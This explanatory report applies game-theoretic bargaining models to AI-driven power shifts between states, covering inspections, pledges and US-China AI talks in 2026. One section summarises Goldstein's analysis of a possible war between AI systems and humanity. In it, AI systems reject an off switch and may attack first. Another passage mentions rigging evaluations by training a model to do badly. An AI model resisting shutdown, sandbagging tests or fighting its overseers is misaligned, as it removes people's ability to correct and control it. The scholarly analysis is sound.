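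Leading AI companies have often been only a short time ahead of their followers, but the gap could widen if AI starts to speed up AI research. A steady or shrinking gap between their unreleased models would be evidence against a lasting lead, but governments rarely have that evidence about their rivals.

### When rivals misjudge who is ahead

Disagreement about AI can prevent an attack as well as cause one. If B thinks superintelligence is impossible, it has no reason to risk war to stop A from building it, even if A is close to success. If B greatly overrates A's progress, it may attack a programme that was never going to threaten it, as the United States did in Iraq.

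Rivals can also disagree about which of them will benefit from AI. Suppose A and B agree that each has a 0.5 chance of winning a war today. As in the two-period example, the winner keeps both days' prizes and war costs each side 0.1, so fighting today is worth 0.9 to each. Each side assumes it will get tomorrow only what it could gain by fighting then. The table shows what happens when each side makes the same forecast about its own strength.

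| Each side's forecast of its own chance tomorrow | Least each will accept today | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | A deal today, but none tomorrow if neither side learns |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Just enough for a deal today, and a deal tomorrow |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.4 | War today |

If both rivals think they are pulling ahead, they are happy to wait, and the danger comes later, when both demand the rewards of a lead that at most one of them has. Rivals who both think they are falling behind each want to fight while the odds are still even, although they can't both be right. Too much pessimism about the future can therefore lead to fighting, just as too much optimism about the present can.

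Kreps argues in the RAND collection that the long, uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival, because states can't tell what their rivals have or intend. She thinks faster development could make war less likely if governments could observe each other's progress. Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is dangerous, because competing companies and countries will take risks with safety, and a state that thinks a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons may feel it has to strike first.

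In the last row of the table, reliable information would prevent the war by showing at least one side that it wasn't falling behind. But if A really was about to gain a decisive advantage, the same information would remove the doubts that had kept B from attacking. Kreps's argument is strongest if the real gap is small or a lead would not be decisive.

An incident in 2026 shows how AI could contribute to a false alarm. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an American intelligence report which claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated that spring, during the war with Iran, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), officials called off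 the operation after finding that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The account relies on anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war".

The mistake was a false alarm about a weapons programme, the kind of error that Debs and Monteiro's model leaves out. It concerned a ship's cargo, so it isn't evidence about how governments judge an AI lead. Officials could check the cargo before anybody boarded the ship, but a report that a rival's secret model was a month from superintelligence would be much harder to check.

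### War between humans and AI systems

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the same bargaining model to conflict between AI systems and humanity. The AI systems in the paper have goals that conflict with people's, can reason strategically, and are roughly as capable as people. Goldstein excludes much weaker systems because they would pose little threat, and much stronger ones because they would not need to bargain.

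Both sides would have many reasons to misjudge their chances in such a conflict. There would be no earlier wars to learn from, and a high score on a test of AI capabilities doesn't translate into a probability of winning a war. AI systems might also analyse evidence very differently from people. Goldstein worries that many people would regard AI systems as permanently docile and assume that humans were certain to win. If humans put their chance at 1, the AI systems put theirs at 0.3, and war cost each side 0.1, no deal would be acceptable to both.

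AI systems would also tend to grow stronger as companies used more data and computing power, sometimes with sudden jumps in ability. Humans might therefore attack early, and AI systems that expected this might attack first. Some of the obvious compromises would make the problem worse. Accepting an off switch would leave AI systems much weaker in the next negotiation, and letting AI systems improve themselves would leave humans weaker. In both cases, the two sides would be bargaining over power itself, as states do when they bargain over defensible land.

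Goldstein adds that a war could be harder to limit. Enemies sometimes restrain themselves by respecting obvious boundaries, such as coastlines or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. AI systems might have no cities, civilians or territory, so both sides would have fewer boundaries to respect.

The analogy with states has limits. AI systems with different goals might never act as one side, although Goldstein argues that they could cooperate without forming a government, as rebels do in a civil war. Humans also build the systems and choose how much computing power to give them, so for now humans have more control over this shift in power than a government has over a foreign rival's growth. Goldstein suggests using that control to cap increases in AI capabilities, but competing countries would have to agree not to exceed the cap.

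## What could align rivals' estimates and make promises credible

Rivals need evidence they both trust to settle a disagreement about current strength. If they foresee a power shift, they need to make the shift smaller or make promises about the future that will be worth keeping. These aims can conflict, because evidence about current strength may also show that one side is about to pull ahead.

### What rivals could show each other

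Under Cold War arms control treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged lists of their missiles and inspected each other's bases. Governments could try something similar with AI, but an AI model is much easier to hide, copy and change than a missile.

| Measure | What it could reveal | What it could miss | Secrets it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exchange | Declared numbers of chips, data centres and AI weapons | Anything a government leaves out | Few beyond the declared figures |
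| Inspections | Whether a declared site matches its description | Undeclared sites and the quality of the software | A site's layout and weak points, which would help a saboteur |
| Shared evaluations | What a particular model can do | Models that nobody submits, and abilities that the tests don't bring out | Abilities the rival didn't know were possible |
| Verification of computing use | The size and timing of large training runs | Hidden chips and more efficient software | Research plans and methods |

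Patell and Guest explain why even a combination of these measures might not reassure a rival. The rival would have to believe that the AI systems it knows about can't or won't be used against it, and that no others exist. Technology for checking a known system is still at an early stage. Anyone with full access to a model can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, so A would have to show that it hadn't altered the model since the test.

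Ruling out hidden systems may require tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country. Suppose A could hide a dangerous training run in any of 50 data centres. Inspectors who visited ten at random would find it one time in five. In the earlier example based on Debs and Monteiro's model, B had to detect three programmes in four to deter A. To reach that rate here, inspectors would have to visit 38 of the 50 data centres.

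Shared evaluations could help even if they were imperfect. In the earlier example of two sides tracking A's strength, when volatility was 1, the typical gap between their estimates was 0.95, and disagreement ruled out a deal in about one year in seven. If both sides also saw the result of one joint test each year, no more accurate than their own intelligence, the gap would shrink to 0.54, and disagreement would rule out a deal in about one year in 32. An error in a joint test shifts both estimates in the same direction, so it widens the gap much less than an error in one side's own intelligence.

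The benefit disappears if either side thinks the other rigged the test, for example by submitting an old model or training the model to do badly. Results would also go out of date quickly, since owners would often replace a model before the next annual test.

A could protect some secrets by letting a neutral laboratory run the test and publish only the score. But B would have to trust the laboratory, and B couldn't tell from the score alone how much the model would help A in a war.

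### When openness leads to an attack

Two cases based on the earlier two-period example show why the same inspection can prevent a war or cause one. B has a 0.8 chance of winning today, the winner keeps both days' prizes, each side loses 0.1 if they fight, and A makes the offers.

An inspection can prevent a war. For example, B's chance of winning may be 0.8 today and 0.7 tomorrow, while A wrongly thinks that today's chance is only 0.6. A then expects 0.4 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.7 from war, and B expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5. These add up to 2.2, but there is only 2 to divide, so no deal looks acceptable to both. If inspectors convince A that B's chance today is 0.8, A expects only 0.3 from war. It then offers B 0.9 of today's prize and 0.6 of tomorrow's, and B accepts.

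**An inspection can start a war.** The rivals agree that B has a 0.8 chance of winning a war today, and B expects a 0.7 chance tomorrow, so they settle on those same terms. Then inspectors discover that A is about to finish a model that will cut B's chance tomorrow to 0.3. Peace is now worth at most 1.2 to B, while war is still worth 1.5, so B attacks.

Before an inspection, B will usually have some idea of the danger. The table assumes that B's chance tomorrow will be 0.7 or 0.3, depending on whether A has the new model, and that inspectors always find out.

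| B's estimate of the chance that A has the model | Peace is worth at most | Without an inspection | With an inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.52 | Peace | 20% chance of war |
| 40% | 1.44 | War | 40% chance of war |

Openness makes war less likely when B was suspicious enough to attack anyway, and more likely when B would otherwise have held off. The cutoff between these cases is 25 percent here. A can't easily avoid the problem by refusing an inspection, because a suspicious B would expect an innocent A to welcome one.

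Openness is safer if A hasn't yet decided whether to build the model, because B's threat to attack can deter A from starting. It is more dangerous when the shift in power comes from economic growth or research that A won't stop.

Inspectors could try to report only on current strength. That would be easier with warships than with AI, because A's current chip count helps B estimate both what A's models can do now and how good its next ones will be.

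One of Patell and Guest's proposals involves this trade-off. The American military keeps its most sensitive technology in Special Access Programs, where officials can sometimes withhold information from most of Congress. Closer oversight of AI-derived weapons in these programmes could reassure rivals, but it could also suggest that such weapons are coming. Patell and Guest expect the benefits to outweigh the risk, because the change would be fairly weak evidence that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage. In the example, weak evidence that raised B's estimate from 20 to 22 percent would do no harm, but the same evidence could lead to war if B's estimate was already 24 percent.

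### Would faster progress bring clarity?

The tracking example partly supports Kreps's argument that faster AI development could make war less likely by shortening the uncertain period before AGI. Suppose both sides know A's strength exactly at first. It then changes by a random amount with a variance of 1, either all in the first year or in equal random steps over ten years, and stays the same after that. Each side gets one reading a year, and the cost of war just offsets a gap of 1 between their estimates.

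| | Change in one year | Change over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in year 1 that disagreement rules out a deal | 8% | Almost none |
| Chance in year 7 | 1.6% | 3% |
| Chance in year 10 | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Expected number of years without a deal, in total | About 0.3 | About 0.3 |

Faster change brings clarity sooner but makes the first few years more dangerous, and in this example the total danger is about the same. Kreps's argument would be stronger if governments could learn quickly from a visible breakthrough, and weaker if one breakthrough led straight to another. If A's strength kept changing each year with a variance of 1, disagreement would continue to rule out a deal in about one year in seven.

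A faster shift in power also does nothing to solve the commitment problem. If both sides can see that A is about to pull far ahead, the faster shift gives B less time to negotiate and a stronger reason to attack immediately.

### A pledge that A would lose by breaking

For an ordinary power shift, even a modest penalty for breaking a promise could prevent war. In the two-period example where B's chance of winning fell from 0.8 to 0.3, B wanted 1.5 and A could credibly offer only 1.2. If A would lose 0.3 by breaking its word, it could credibly promise B half of tomorrow's prize, which is just enough to keep B from attacking.

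Patell and Guest ask whether such a penalty could work when A is about to gain a decisive advantage. In their "tying hands" game, A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which.

1. A pledges not to use its advantage against B. Breaking the pledge would cost A an amount m, perhaps in lost reputation.
2. B decides whether to attack. A preventive war costs each side c and ends the game.
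3. If B hasn't attacked, A gets its advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

V_D is what an aggressive A would gain from domination, and V_B is what B would lose. V_B is larger than c, so B would rather fight now than be dominated later.

| Outcome | Restrained A gets | Aggressive A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| B attacks | −c | −c | −c |
| A keeps its pledge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A breaks its pledge | −m | V_D − m | −V_B |

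A restrained A has no reason to break its pledge. An aggressive A would get V_D − m by breaking it and 0 by keeping it, so it keeps the pledge only if

V_D ≤ m

Suppose c is 1, V_D is 5 and V_B is 10. If the penalty for breaking the pledge is 3, an aggressive A still gains 2 by breaking it. If the penalty is at least 5, even an aggressive A will keep the pledge, so B can safely wait.

B can't use the pledge to find out which kind of A it faces. Suppose B took a pledge as proof of restraint and attacked any A that refused to make one. An aggressive A would then get −1 if it refused. If it pledged, it would get 2 when m is 3 and 0 when m is 5, so it would always pledge, just as a restrained A would. The pledge works only by making domination unprofitable.

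Patell and Guest find an exception when an aggressive A also fears that B might catch up if A leaves its advantage unused. If A fears this more than a preventive war and the penalty is at least V_D + c, it refuses to make the pledge. B then learns that A is aggressive and attacks.

Spending money to show goodwill doesn't help either if A pays the same amount whatever it does later. In the example, avoiding a preventive war is worth 1 to a restrained A, which gets 0 instead of −1, and 6 to an aggressive A, which gets 5 instead of −1. An aggressive A will therefore pay any amount that a restrained one would.

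### Why doubt makes reassurance easier

Patell and Guest calculate that if there is a probability p that new leaders or a change of heart will make a restrained A exploit its advantage, B will wait only if

p ≤ c ÷ V_B

In the example, B will tolerate a chance of up to 10 percent. A penalty of 5 would still restrain A after such a change if the new leaders valued domination at 5, but not if they valued it at 8.

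This assumes B is certain that A will get a decisive advantage. If B thought the chance was only 25 percent, it would tolerate up to a 40 percent chance that A would use the advantage against it, because 0.25 × 0.4 × 10 = 1, the cost of attacking. A would still need to reassure B, but it would have much less doubt to remove. Patell and Guest consider this kind of uncertainty more realistic, so they think reassurance is more feasible than it is in the basic game.

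A's own boasts could undo this advantage. If an American president convinced China that the winner of the AI race would dominate the world, American promises would have to be much more credible to keep China from attacking.

### Finding a large enough penalty

Leaders who break a public promise can face penalties from voters or other governments, which political scientists call audience costs. Patell and Guest doubt that these penalties would be enough to make promises credible. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival if the United States gained from it. Other governments might no longer be able to impose penalties.

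The penalty for breaking a promise might have to be large. Suppose A promised B half of a yearly prize forever, and the discount factor was 0.95. If A could take everything without a fight, breaking the promise would be worth ten times the full yearly prize to A.

A refundable deposit could provide a more concrete penalty. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its pledge. The chips could stay abroad indefinitely, so A couldn't wait to get its deposit back before attacking, as it could with money returned on a fixed date.

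But A would have to hand over enough to outweigh what it would gain from domination, and powerful AI might make today's most valuable assets seem trivial. If A had a decisive advantage, it might also take its chips back by force. The host could make this harder by destroying the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on B, so A would have to strike both countries at once.

Patell and Guest also consider automatic penalties, such as cutting the power to military data centres if sensors detect an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial precedent. Under that deal, United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. An automatic penalty would be harder for A to escape, but a false alarm or a trick by B could set it off.

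Another option is to remove the ability to attack. A weapon could have built-in controls that let it fire only after an enemy attack. Both sides would have a reason to feed such a weapon false data, since A might want to fire first and B might want the weapon to stay locked. A weapon that shuts down when it crosses a certain border is simpler, because it only has to track its own location. B would still have to check that A hadn't removed the controls or built other weapons without them.

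Some less drastic measures could come sooner. Congress could demand a bigger role in decisions to use force, and developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Patell and Guest don't think any one of these would be enough, but several together might reassure a rival already unsure whether it was in danger.

Promises would be easier to keep if the advantage were smaller, so rivals could try to limit the shift by bargaining over power, as in the naval treaties. They would then face the problem of verifying computing use.

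### How containment can make cooperation more believable

B may have options between trusting A completely and going to war. *Hedging for Better Bets* (Yoder 2019) models a declining state that doesn't know whether a rising state's interests conflict with its own. The declining state hedges by partly containing the rising state. This gives a hostile rising state less reason to pretend to be friendly, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions.

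For example, suppose B thinks there is an even chance that A is hostile and will attack if that chance exceeds 40 percent. A friendly A always cooperates. Without containment, a hostile A pretends to be friendly 90 percent of the time, because B then lets it grow freely. After seeing A cooperate, B's estimate that A is hostile is

0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) = 47 percent

so B still attacks. If containment makes pretending less rewarding and a hostile A does it only 30 percent of the time, B's estimate after cooperation falls to 23 percent, and B waits. These numbers only illustrate the logic, but Yoder finds that cooperation can be informative enough to prevent preventive war even when the expected shift is large. Rational preventive war then occurs only when the declining state knows that its rival's goals are incompatible with its own.

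In Patell and Guest's game, an aggressive A always hides its intentions, partly because B can only attack or do nothing. Giving B the option of limited containment would change what A gains by hiding. But if A expects a decisive advantage, it might put up with years of containment to get it, so containment is probably more useful against ordinary growth than against a sudden breakthrough.

American policy towards China has some features of a hedge. In November 2026 the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to AI chips in the same week that the two countries' leaders met to discuss cooperation on AI. But it is less clear than in Yoder's model which state is rising. China may be rising economically, while an American lead in AI could give China more to fear from future shifts in power.

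### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China had already agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. President Trump and President Xi met in Washington in September 2026, and the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). But both governments then published statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), that set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and promised a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

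In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps to make rivals less opaque and help them communicate. She points out that these measures have no enforcement or verification and would not restrain AI development or change the balance of AI power. They could still reduce the risk of accidental escalation. China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation".

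In terms of the bargaining models, an incident channel mainly remedies false alarms. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network by accident, a prompt warning might stop China from treating it as the start of an attack. China would still have to decide whether to believe the warning, since a government that had attacked on purpose could also claim it was an accident. Public statements made before the two leaders met again in November hadn't explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

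The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). If the two governments used similar tests, they would be less likely to measure progress differently. But sharing methods reveals less than sharing results, and Bessent described the exchange only as something he expected.

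After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The agreement could reduce the danger of a machine starting a war by mistake, but a rival can't easily see whether a human made a decision or merely approved a computer's recommendation. It also doesn't limit how powerful either side's AI becomes. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global AI rules, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

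Other ideas remain proposals. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing forum that draws on the U.S. and Chinese militaries' existing maritime safety talks. They think such talks last when meetings are regular, the agenda is narrow and both sides get something useful. An article from Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at a Beijing university, suggests starting with AI misuse by groups other than governments, including cyberattacks and biological threats. Rivals can cooperate on this without revealing much about their own military strength. That makes agreement easier, but it also means the cooperation would do little to bring their estimates closer together.

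Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* discusses two plans that it considers too ambitious for the next phase of talks. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, suggests that the governments define red lines for matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Clear red lines could show each side what its rival would not tolerate, but only limits on capabilities would reduce a future power shift. Those limits would need the most intrusive verification, and neither government has agreed to any.
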